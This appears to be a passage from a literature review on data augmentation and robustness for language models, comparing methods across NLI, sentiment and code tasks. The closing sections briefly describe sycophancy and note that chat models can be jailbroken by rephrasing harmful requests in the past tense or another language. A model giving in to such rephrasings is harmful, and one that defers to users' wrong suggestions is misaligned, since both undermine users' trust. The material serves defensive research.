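| Training data | GPT-4o-mini, hard | GPT-4o-mini, easier | Gemini, hard | Gemini, easier | Command R, hard | Command R, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 | – | – |
| SNLI only | 59.6 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| With short, simple examples | 58.8 | 83.3 | 64.4 | 83.6 | 56.5 | 83.6 |
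| With long, complex examples | 60.9 | 82.2 | 68.7 | 83.5 | 58.2 | 83.8 |

Short, simple examples improved all three models on the easier sets but made them worse on the hard ones. Lengthening the premises without making the reasoning harder did not help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 58.4% on the hard sets. Long, complex examples raised average scores on the hard sets by 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 points for Gemini. Accuracy on SNLI changed by at most 0.2 points in these tests.

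For GPT-4o-mini, the gain on the hard sets came almost entirely from Adversarial NLI, whose premises are also several sentences long, and accuracy hardly changed on the other three. Half of the gain from short examples on the easier sets came from SciTail. Fine-tuning on SNLI had lowered accuracy on SciTail from 84.6% to 72.6%, and the synthetic examples recovered most of that loss, bringing accuracy back to 81.7%.

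Enlarging the dataset did not fully restore performance on the hard sets. Every fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini scored lower on them than the same model without fine-tuning. For a developer whose inputs resemble the hard sets, not fine-tuning was the better choice in these experiments.

The benefit seems to come from variety in general rather than from familiar subjects. When Stacey and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on synthetic examples written for MNLI's own training genres, it scored 87.8% on those genres, compared with 87.9% after training on short examples about unrelated subjects.

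Human-written data can supply the same variety. When Stacey and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 MNLI examples, its average on FEVER, SciTail and the literal inference set was 81.6%, compared with 74.7% when they used SNLI and 80.0% when they used SNLI plus short synthetic examples. Adding synthetic examples to the MNLI data barely changed results on the easier sets, though complex synthetic examples raised the average on the harder sets from 56.8% to 58.3%. A developer with a narrow dataset therefore has more to gain from synthetic examples than one whose data already covers several genres.

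### Selecting hard examples that people wrote

SNLI has about 550,000 training examples, so a developer with a budget for 10,000 can also choose harder human ones. Stacey and colleagues took a second sample of 10,000 and tried several ways of picking 500 replacements per label from it. One was to pick pairs that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini misclassified. Another was to have the original model rate each pair's difficulty from 1 to 10. The most successful was to pick the pairs about which the fine-tuned model was least certain, as measured by the entropy of its prediction:

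$$H(x)=-\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k$$

With three labels, a confident prediction of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.39, while an uncertain prediction of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) has an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10.

One of the researchers inspected 50 examples from each method, rated their difficulty from 1 to 10 and counted the labels that seemed wrong. The table shows these ratings alongside GPT-4o-mini's accuracy.

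| Replacements | Difficulty | Doubtful labels | Hard sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SNLI only) | 3.8 | 4% | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Misclassified SNLI pairs | 5.9 | 54% | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| Uncertain SNLI pairs | 5.3 | 24% | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| SNLI pairs that the model rated difficult | 4.4 | 16% | 60.5 | 79.9 |
| Short, simple synthetic pairs | 3.4 | 4% | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| Long, complex synthetic pairs | 4.5 | 12% | 60.9 | 82.2 |

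Harder examples more often had doubtful labels. The misclassified pairs were the most difficult, but more than half of their labels seemed wrong, and they brought no improvement. Uncertain pairs were nearly as difficult and had fewer than half as many label errors. The synthetic data had the same trade-off. Short examples had reliable labels but were easier than SNLI, while the complex prompts raised both the difficulty and the error rate.

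Checking the labels therefore matters most for difficult examples. When trained on the long, complex examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 60.9% on the hard sets if eight predictions had to agree on each label, and 58.6% without that requirement. The check made almost no difference for the simpler examples in MNLI's genres. But a model's predictions are least likely to agree on the hardest pairs, so the check probably removes some good examples along with the bad.

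The gain from uncertain pairs is smaller and less widespread than it appears in the table. In a repeat with 20 seeds, these pairs raised average accuracy on the hard sets from 59.6% to 60.5%, a statistically significant gain. About four-fifths of it came from the set about causes and effects, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.9% (guessing would score 50%). On the other five hard sets, accuracy changed by less than one point.

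Nearly all of the gain from another method also came from that set. This method joined three hypotheses about the same premise into one and raised the hard average to 60.8%. Each cause-and-effect hypothesis contains two statements (such as "It was fragile" and "It was small"), so training on joined hypotheses may have helped the model handle that form. Selecting uncertain examples had little effect in mathematics, where replacing half of 10,000 training problems raised GPT-4o-mini's average on seven outside test sets from 19.1% to 19.9%.

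### Why a few replacements can do more than a large addition

What a model learns from new examples depends partly on their share of the training data. In a set of 10,000, 1,500 synthetic examples make up 15%. If they were added to all of SNLI, they would make up only 0.3%, and reaching 15% would take about 97,000. The WANLI results fit this, since the same 103,000 examples helped more when they replaced part of MNLI than when they were added to all of it.

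Replacement also works because the examples it removes were contributing little. Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 SNLI examples. As the training set grew, accuracy on SNLI rose from 92.2% to 92.8%, but average accuracy stayed at about 59.6% on the harder test sets and fell from 81.0% to 79.2% on the easier ones. After the first few thousand examples, more caption-based data taught the model little about inference in general and may have fitted it more closely to SNLI.

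A fixed budget also makes the comparison fairer than in most studies of augmentation. The number of examples and passes stays the same, so longer training cannot explain the gains. It is also cheaper. Stacey and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 examples cost about $5, and that the cost would rise to $55 with all of WANLI added, or to $340 with Hosseini and colleagues' synthetic data added.

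Stacey and colleagues did not test whether adding the 1,500 examples to the full 10,000 would have worked as well. It might have, since they would still have made up 13% of the training set. Replacing more examples does not always help. When uncertain pairs made up 30% or 45% of the training set instead of 15%, the hard average fell from 61.1% to 59.4% and 60.2%, respectively, while the easier average rose by about a point. They suggest that difficult examples can become over-represented.

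### Encoders and larger models

Most of the augmentation experiments used encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text and output a label. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Command R are autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, and are probably far larger. Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on SNLI and compared them. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. DeBERTa is a later and stronger encoder than RoBERTa.

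| Model | SNLI training examples | SNLI | Hard sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 550,000 | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | 550,000 | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

With less than 2% of the training data, the larger models beat the best encoder by 11 to 17 points on the hard sets. The encoders did as well or slightly better on SNLI, so the difference would not have shown up in an in-distribution test. Switching from DeBERTa to GPT-4o-mini raised the average score on the hard sets by 11 points, while the best data-selection or synthetic-data method raised GPT-4o-mini's average by less than two points. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research.

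The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Two rounds of Adversarial NLI consist of examples that people wrote to make RoBERTa answer wrongly, and WANLI's test set contains examples that a filter chose because RoBERTa's predictions on them were unstable. Both put RoBERTa at a disadvantage. Some of the test sets may also have been in the larger models' pre-training data. But the larger models also led on implied conclusions, a set that wasn't built against RoBERTa, scoring 59% to 67% while DeBERTa-large scored 46%. On the easier sets, GPT-4o-mini was level with DeBERTa-large.

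The amount of fine-tuning also differs. GPT-4o-mini did worse on the easier sets as its SNLI training grew, and the encoders had 55 times as much SNLI training data. Stacey and colleagues did not train an encoder on only 10,000 examples, so their results don't show whether the full dataset harmed the encoders.

Size and pre-training are more likely explanations for the gap than the type of model. Hosseini and colleagues' three T5 models share a design and MNLI training data, but their accuracy on Adversarial NLI rose with size, from 31.3% to 40.2% to 55.4%. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares encoders and autoregressive models with matching training, and the encoders did better at classification. An encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while an autoregressive model with 400 million scored 88.2.

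## Which methods win when they are tested side by side?

Most papers on augmentation introduce a method and compare it with only a few others. Their base models, training data and test sets differ, so nobody can rank the methods by comparing published gains. A fair comparison would fine-tune the same base model with each method, give each method the same computing time and number of added examples, and repeat every run with several random seeds. It would also use test sets that no method was designed for. The HANS test set, for example, favours a method that adds inverted sentences.

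No comparison so far meets all of these conditions. Several meet some of them, and their results often differ from those in the papers that introduced the methods.

### How much can two runs of the same model differ?

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer. All the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But on the HANS pairs with full word overlap and no entailment, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each construction.

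| Construction | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrases | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| Relative clauses | 9 | 33 | 67 | 14 |
| Conjunctions | 12 | 45 | 72 | 15 |
| Passives | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All five | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well, so small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later supported this, reporting that the runs that used syntax and the runs that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss.

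The spread between runs determines how many are needed to compare two methods. If single runs have a standard deviation *s* and each method gets *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\text{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With *s* = 12 points and five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 7.6 points, so a difference of less than about 15 points could be due to chance. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 46 runs per method. Min and colleagues' gain of 45 points from inverted sentences is far too large to be due to chance. The overall HANS score is more stable, with a standard deviation of perhaps two or three points, because most of its other categories vary little. But HiddenCut's gain of 3.4 points could still be due to chance if it comes from a single run and RoBERTa varies as much as BERT.

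Seeds can also matter on ordinary test data. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the same dataset averaged 69.7% accuracy, plus or minus 13.9 points. One model identified no positive examples correctly.

Choosing the run that does best on development data doesn't necessarily help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on the paraphrase task MRPC. The test error of BERT-base had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but most of that reflected the particular examples in the test set. On unlimited test data, the estimated standard deviation was only 0.21 points. The 15% of runs that did best on development data were therefore only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For BERT-large, the same estimate was 2.08 points, so its runs really differed in quality.

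### Seven methods on film reviews

Altinisik and colleagues compared seven methods from three families, using the same BERT model and the same tests:

- SSMBA and back-translation, which rewrite the training examples before training starts;
- A2T, its variant with a masked language model, and BERT-Attack, which substitute words during training;
- true-label training and the smoothness penalty, which perturb embeddings.

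They trained one set of models on IMDb and another on Rotten Tomatoes, then attacked each model with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO. BAE hides part of the text and has BERT fill the gap, while PSO uses a swarm-based algorithm to search for the best combination of substitutes. They also tested the models on Yelp reviews, a different domain. They describe the model as BERT-small, but it was probably BERT-base, since its accuracy on the two film datasets (93.5% and 85.3%) is close to what Yoo and Qi measured for BERT.

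The table shows the average success rate of the four attacks (%), accuracy on Yelp (%) and training time (minutes). "RT" means models trained on Rotten Tomatoes.

| Training | Attack success, IMDb | Attack success, RT | Yelp, IMDb model | Yelp, RT model | Minutes, IMDb | Minutes, RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 62.0 | 91.2 | 87.1 | 79 | 38 |
| SSMBA | 61.0 | 60.3 | 91.2 | 87.7 | 113 | 46 |
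| Back-translation | 41.6 | 56.5 | 91.5 | 87.8 | 211 | 66 |
| A2T | 59.5 | 56.1 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 1,601 | 449 |
| A2T with masked language model | 49.2 | 57.2 | 89.2 | 81.8 | 1,494 | 505 |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6 | 56.1 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 1,495 | 462 |
| Smoothness penalty | 71.4 | 61.5 | 92.1 | 81.8 | 163 | 64 |
| True-label training | 66.2 | 60.5 | 92.1 | 88.2 | 158 | 69 |

On IMDb, training with word substitutions took roughly 25 hours, compared with 80 minutes for ordinary training. It made the models harder to fool but lowered their accuracy on Yelp in all six comparisons. BERT-Attack caused the largest drop, from 87.1% to 80.4% for the model trained on Rotten Tomatoes. That model's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes fell by only 0.7 points, so testing only on in-distribution data would have missed most of the harm. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that some substitutions change a review's meaning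 and leave it with the wrong label.

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on substituted words protects best against attacks, but their results only partly support this. On IMDb, back-translation had the lowest average attack success rate by almost eight points, and on Rotten Tomatoes it was within half a point of the best methods. It was also the only method that improved on ordinary training in all four columns of attack and Yelp results, and it took about a seventh as long as the substitution methods. They suggest that a translation system can produce better and more varied copies of long IMDb reviews, which could explain why back-translation helped less with the single sentences of Rotten Tomatoes.

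The averages also hide large differences between attacks. The next table gives success rates against some of the IMDb models, in per cent.

| Attack | Ordinary | A2T | BERT-Attack | Back-translation | True-label training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.6 | 86.5 | 72.8 | 45.9 | 94.7 |
| A2T | 59.5 | 51.1 | 49.4 | 36.4 | 43.0 |
| BAE | 68.8 | 65.0 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 61.0 |
| PSO | 46.4 | 35.3 | 30.2 | 42.8 | 66.2 |

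True-label training with perturbed embeddings made the model much harder to fool with A2T but much easier to fool with TextFooler and PSO. Whether the method appears to improve robustness therefore depends on which attack is used to test it.

A2T training lowered the success rate of the A2T attack surprisingly little, from 59.5% to 51.1%, whereas Yoo and Qi had reported a fall from 42.9% to 12.7% on the same dataset. Back-translation protected better against A2T than training on A2T's own examples did. The training or the attack must have differed between the two studies, so neither result is a reliable estimate of what A2T training does in general.

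The embedding methods may also have been tested with perturbations that were too small. Altinisik and colleagues limited the perturbations to a length of 0.003, and Li, Xu and colleagues found that PGD gave almost no protection at a radius of 0.01 but a great deal at a radius of 1. The methods' weak resistance to attacks in this comparison is therefore little evidence of how they would perform with larger perturbations.

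### Are the gains on Yelp real?

True-label training produced the best Yelp accuracy with both training sets, with gains of 0.9 and 1.1 points. The smoothness penalty did almost as well when the model was trained on IMDb, but with Rotten Tomatoes as the training set its accuracy fell to 81.8%, more than five points below ordinary training.

The smoothness penalty's drop may be due to an unlucky run. The paper doesn't report how many seeds were used, and the Yelp scores appear unstable. In Yoo and Qi's experiments, an ordinary BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes scored 90.6% on Yelp, 3.5 points more than the ordinary BERT here. If two baselines can differ by that much, a gain of one point is weak evidence for a method. The losses from word substitution are more credible because they occurred with all three methods and both training sets, and Yoo and Qi also found a loss when training on Rotten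 Tomatoes and testing on Yelp.

To find out why perturbed embeddings might help, Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT to label parts of speech and looked for the neurons most closely associated with each label. They report that the embedding methods produced more specialised neurons. For third-person singular verbs, for example, 40% of the words that most strongly activated the selected neurons had the right label after ordinary training, and 90% did after true-label training. But for past-tense verbs, the share fell from 100% to zero. When they predicted parts of speech from the ten highest-ranked neurons alone, accuracy was 34.2% with ordinary training, 35.3% with true-label training and 38.6% with the smoothness penalty. The smoothness penalty scored highest here but did badly on Yelp, and tagging is a different task from judging reviews, so this analysis doesn't explain the Yelp results.

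Yelp is also an easy test of how well a model handles a new domain. Yuan and colleagues trained T5-large on Amazon product reviews with three labels. It scored 90.9% on Amazon and 89.3% on Yelp, but 75.2% on sentences from film reviews, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences written to fool a model. Ordinary training loses less than two points on Yelp, so other methods have little room to show an advantage there.

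### Five tasks with harder test sets

Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark called BOSS to make such comparisons harder and more uniform. They had surveyed 25 earlier works on robustness and found that researchers mostly chose test sets by popularity, with no common standard. BOSS has five tasks, each with one large, varied training dataset and three outside test sets. The outside sets had to come from different sources and, with a few exceptions, differ in meaning from the training data, as measured by the distance between their average sentence vectors. Among the candidates that remained, the team favoured those on which an ordinary fine-tuned model lost the most accuracy.

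They then compared ordinary fine-tuning with five other methods. EDA and FreeLB belong to the augmentation families. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already handles well, label smoothing discourages complete confidence in any label, and an ensemble method tries to keep the model from learning known biases. The table shows each task's average published score across the three outside test sets, measured as accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the other two. It leaves out EDA, whose BOSS results appear to contain errors, and the ensemble method, which has no results for two tasks.

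| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | Focal loss | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| Toxic comments | 63.4 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 62.8 |
| NLI | 45.5 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 46.2 |
| Finding names | 54.2 | 55.1 | 52.3 | 54.7 |
| Question answering | 50.8 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| All 15 test sets | 54.3 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 54.0 |

Of these methods, only FreeLB raised the overall average, by 0.9 points. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning on nine of the 15 outside test sets and worse on six. The ensemble method did worse on every outside test set it was tried on except the tweets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning remains a strong baseline and that no method helps consistently across the test sets of a task.

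FreeLB's largest gain, 6.1 points, came on a set of toxic comments altered with typos and distracting sentences. It is uncertain how much of this gain is due to FreeLB, because the paper gives two different scores for the ordinary model on that set, 57.5% in one table and 50.7% in another that is supposed to repeat the same result. That 6.8-point difference is larger than FreeLB's gain. The comparison also reports only one score per method, without showing how much scores vary between seeds.

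A bigger model helped more than any of the training methods. On the 12 out-of-distribution test sets that don't involve named entity recognition, T5-3B with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 57.1%, compared with 54.3% for the smaller baseline and 55.2% for FreeLB. Most of the difference came from NLI, where T5-3B averaged 51.9%.

### Progress along the line, or above it?

A method that improves in-distribution accuracy often improves out-of-distribution accuracy too, without making the model less sensitive to a change in where the data comes from. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) separated these effects in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, a study of over 350 models. They adapted most of the models with SQuAD's training data and tested all of them on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets, including questions about news, Amazon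 reviews, Reddit posts and medical articles.

For ordinary fine-tuned models, the score on SQuAD predicts the average score on the other datasets well. If β is the trend line fitted to these models, the effective robustness of a model *f* is the distance between its actual score and the prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\text{score}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{score}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose the line predicts an outside score of 60 for models that score 90 on SQuAD, and 61 for models that score 91. A method that raises a model's SQuAD score from 90 to 91 and its outside score from 60 to 61 has an effective robustness of zero. The developer still gains a point on unfamiliar text, but any other way of raising the SQuAD score by one point would have produced the same gain.

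Awadalla and colleagues tested FreeLB and RXF, a family of methods that includes the random-noise method R3F. Models trained with either one stayed close to the line, as did models of different designs and sizes and models fine-tuned by changing only a small share of their parameters. Only models with little or no fine-tuning were clearly above it.

This is consistent with FreeLB's small gains on BOSS. In question answering, FreeLB raised the SQuAD score by 0.4 points and the average on three outside datasets by 1.1. Yuan and colleagues found that once a model does well on SQuAD, a small further improvement there usually comes with a larger one on other datasets, so FreeLB's gain on the outside datasets could also be what is expected from its higher SQuAD score.

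Awadalla and colleagues ran most models only once, but when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with different seeds, its effective robustness didn't differ much on average. Variation between seeds therefore seems to matter less for an average over many natural datasets than for a challenge set that tests one shortcut.

The two kinds of accuracy don't always rise together. On NLI, Yuan and colleagues found that as accuracy on MNLI rose from a low level, accuracy on the outside sets first fell and then rose. They suggest that a model first learns to detect word overlap and only later learns enough about the task to stop relying on it. Two methods could therefore appear to differ in robustness only because training stopped at different stages of learning the task.

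### Other data, other training objectives

Gokhale and colleagues tested changes to the data alongside debiasing, which changes the training so that a model relies less on known or suspected biases. For question answering with BERT, debiasing raised the average on six outside datasets from 32.9% to 34.3% and improved results on each one. Debiasing did better than EDA, but adding other question-answering datasets raised the average by almost ten points. A developer who has related human-written data would therefore do better to add it than to rely on debiasing or EDA.

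The methods ranked differently against attacks. An attack program needed an average of 19.6 attempts to fool the ordinary question-answering model, 20.4 after debiasing, 21.9 after EDA and 22.0 with the additional datasets. EDA's altered questions thus gave nearly as much protection as the real questions in the additional datasets, although they did not improve accuracy on other sources.

On NLI, debiasing cut RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI from 89.6% to 81.8%. It raised the average HANS score from 46.1% to 51.2%, but the average of the seven other outside scores barely changed, from 68.4% to 68.6%. Like the data changes in that experiment, debiasing helped mainly on HANS, and EDA achieved nearly the same HANS score with a much smaller loss on SNLI.

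In 2025, Bae and colleagues compared rewritten copies, counterfactual edits and several robust training objectives on RoBERTa-large, with three seeds for each. The comparison included their own method, SALAD, which they could have tuned more carefully than the others. EDA beat crowdworkers' edits on outside sentiment data, and that result doesn't depend on SALAD.

### Families of methods by kind of shift

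In 2021, Wang and colleagues noted that researchers had hardly studied whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. Comparisons since then suggest that it often doesn't, but the evidence has many gaps. The table shows the results for each family of augmentation. A dash means that none of the results discussed so far covers that combination.

The most important gaps are in the column for edits that change the correct label. Word substitution and embedding perturbation both train a model to keep its answer when the wording changes. Testing on label-changing edits would show whether the model also keeps its answer when it shouldn't, but none of these results includes that test for either family of methods.

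| Family | Attacks on the wording | Challenge sets for a known shortcut | Edits that change the label | Text from another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution during training | Usually helps, most against similar attacks | – | – | No average gain in one study, losses of 1 to 7 points in another |
| Examples people write to fool a model | – | No gain on HANS after twenty rounds | – | Often worse than ordinary examples |
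| Embedding perturbation | From large gains to harm, depending on the radius and the attack | 4 points on Adversarial SQuAD, when used in pre-training | – | Usually about 1 point, with one loss of 5 |
| Syntactic examples | Helps against similar paraphrases | Large gains on some constructions, harm on passives | Large gains on the same kinds of edit | Almost no change on new MNLI genres |
| Partial views | – | 0 to 8 points, most when hiding suspected shortcuts | 1 to 3 points on film reviews | 0 to 3 points with light masking |
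| Counterfactual edits | – | No better than ordinary examples | Large gains on similar edits | About 4 points on sentiment, no advantage on NLI |
| Rewritten copies | 6 to 22 points with back-translation, 2 to 3 with SSMBA | About 5 points on HANS with EDA | Tested in the 2025 comparison with SALAD | Usually 0 to 2 points, about 5 in one sentiment test |
| New examples written by models | – | 11 points on HANS with WANLI, no consistent change with examples that imitate MNLI | – | Gains for small models or narrow training data |

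## Do these methods carry over to models that generate text?

Almost all the results so far come from models that choose from a short list of labels or mark an answer in a passage. A chat model or coding assistant writes its answer one token at a time, and a request to summarise a report has many good answers. A training example contains only one of them. The usual loss adds up the cross-entropy of every token in that reference answer *y*, given the prompt *x* and the tokens before it:

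$$\ell(x,y)=-\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

This penalises the model for giving an equally good answer in different words, so the model learns the reference answer's style and quality as well as its content.

The prompt can also vary, and rewording it can change which answer is right. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) give an example of a rewording that they describe as preserving the meaning. The original prompt asks for a function that checks whether a list contains any two numbers closer than a threshold. The altered prompt asks it to check that "any two numbers are closer together" than the threshold, which could mean every pair. For the list 1, 1.1, 5 and a threshold of 0.3, the original check gives "true", but checking every pair gives "false". Sample outputs in the prompt show which meaning is intended, but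 without them, training on the altered prompt and the original program could teach a wrong answer.

### Training a model on its own answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) extend the consistency loss to generated text in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The model first answers a clean prompt. The researchers then add something that should not change the answer, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, and train the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt.

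Answers from an older model can be worse than what the current model would write, or follow outdated guidelines. In tests on Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models trained on their own answers resisted users' wrong suggestions more often (with one tie) than models trained on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also scored higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. But if the model's answer to the clean prompt is wrong, training on it reinforces the error.

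A model can also learn to ignore information it should use. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four versions of consistency training on 1,213 multiple-choice questions with suggested answers. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions at least as much. On Gemma, the drop for correct suggestions was 1.10 to 1.32 times the drop for wrong ones.

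The benefit was weaker for five kinds of hint that were absent from training. The training prompts also always put the suggestion before the question, and two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the errors when the suggestion came at the end. These models answered with a single letter, so the results are only indirect evidence about longer answers.

### Instructions with disturbed words

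Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, applied random word edits like those in EDA to instruction tuning, which trains a pre-trained model to follow requests. They combined three datasets with 122,806 instructions and responses. They altered instructions in one of six ways: deleting function words such as "the", deleting a quarter of all words, shuffling a quarter, replacing a quarter with words predicted by BERT, inserting extra words predicted by BERT, or misspelling a quarter. They left the responses unchanged. Each altered instruction replaced its original, so every model was trained on the same number of examples.

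They fine-tuned two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions disturbed, and tested them at the same five levels. The table compares training on only clean instructions (before the arrow) with training on only disturbed ones (after it). Scores are percentages on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks. In the "disturbed" columns, every test instruction was disturbed.

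| Model | MMLU, clean | MMLU, disturbed | BIG-Bench Hard, clean | BIG-Bench Hard, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74.3 → 74.3 | 68.9 → 69.2 | 66.8 → 66.6 | 50.6 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.8 → 66.0 | 60.7 → 61.2 | 63.0 → 66.2 | 56.5 → 56.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 85.8 → 85.8 | 80.5 → 80.6 | 83.8 → 83.6 | 70.8 → 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 78.1 → 78.6 | 71.4 → 72.8 | 81.8 → 81.7 | 70.1 → 70.8 |

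Training on disturbed instructions barely lowered scores on clean tests, but it gave little protection against disturbances. Disturbing the MMLU instructions lowered Llama 70B's score by 6.7 points after clean training and by 5.8 points after noisy training. The largest gain on disturbed tests was 3.2 points for Qwen 7B, which had scored 54.9% on the same disturbed tasks before any instruction tuning. That gain mostly offset a drop caused by the fine-tuning itself. Llama 8B's gain on clean BIG-Bench Hard is probably not a real trend, since its scores at the intermediate training levels fluctuated between 62.7% and 66.0%.

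Some results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, appear to be wrong. After clean training, Llama 70B scored 82.3% on the original problems, 13.7% when a quarter of them were disturbed and 47.5% when all were. The 13.7% should have been around 60% or higher, because three-quarters of the problems were unchanged. A program that counted correct answers only on disturbed problems but divided by the total would produce roughly these figures. When every problem was disturbed, noisy training raised three models' scores by 0.5 to 1.3 points and lowered Llama 8B's by 0.3.

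In a separate experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every training instruction. Llama 8B then scored 58.0% on ordinary GSM8K, compared with 56.0% after training on the intact instructions, a difference about as large as the standard deviation. They suggest the model can infer the task from the rest of the example. Another explanation is that these benchmarks mostly measure what the models already knew. Qwen 7B scored 74.3% on MMLU both before and after instruction tuning, so MMLU would hardly show whether training on bad instructions had harmed it.

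Adding noise makes some instructions impossible to follow correctly. Deleting "French" from "Translate the sentence into French" while keeping the French response trains the model to guess the language. The benchmarks don't measure this harm. The test noise was also of the same six kinds as the training noise, so the experiment provides no evidence about other kinds.

### Altered prompts for code

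Liu and colleagues did test for transfer to other kinds of change. They fine-tuned five code models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, one of them at two numerical precisions, on 30,087 programming instructions and answers. They used nine methods to alter the instructions by character (typos, swapped letters and changed capitals), word (synonyms and inflections) and sentence (back-translation and changes of tense). These methods combine EDA's word edits with rewriting, but the altered instructions again replaced the originals instead of being added to them.

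The table gives averages over the six set-ups on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. Both training and testing used a mixture of all nine changes. The first two score columns show the percentage of problems for which the model's program passed all the tests. The last column gives relative degradation, the share of the original score that a model loses on altered prompts.

| Fine-tuning | Original prompts | Altered prompts | Relative degradation |
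|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 6.2 | 78.2 |
| On original instructions | 30.9 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| On altered instructions | 29.9 | 26.8 | 8.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement. Training on altered instructions added half a point on altered prompts but lowered scores on original ones by one point. The extra gain came from CodeLlama-7B, which improved by 3.9 and 1.7 points at the two precisions. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model, got worse on original prompts (51.5% to 50.0%) and altered ones (45.2% to 42.4%).

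Liu and colleagues conclude that training on altered instructions makes models more robust, but they rely mainly on relative degradation, which also improves when a model gets worse on original prompts. For example, StarCoderBase-1B's relative degradation fell from 16.0% to 12.4% because its score on original prompts fell from 21.3% to 20.2%. It solved slightly fewer altered problems (17.7%, down from 17.9%).

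The same distinction matters for transfer. Liu and colleagues trained StarCoderBase-1B on one level of change at a time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training instructions | Original prompts | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character changes | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
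| Sentence changes | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Training on one level of change and testing on another gave a lower score than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six cases, and the two gains were under one point. Transfer within a level was slightly better. Training on typos or swapped letters improved accuracy on prompts with changed capitals by 1.2 and 1.5 points. To protect this small model from several kinds of change, a developer has to train on all of them, and even then the gains on word and sentence changes were tiny.

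### Widening the range of adversarial prompts

Some chat models refuse a harmful request that comes with an elaborate attack but comply when the same request is in the past tense or another language. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* attributes this to a gap in what adversarial training covers. Embedding perturbation searches for the worst vectors near each training prompt, but even a thorough search misses the rest of the distribution, because a small, fixed set of prompts represents very little of what people can write.

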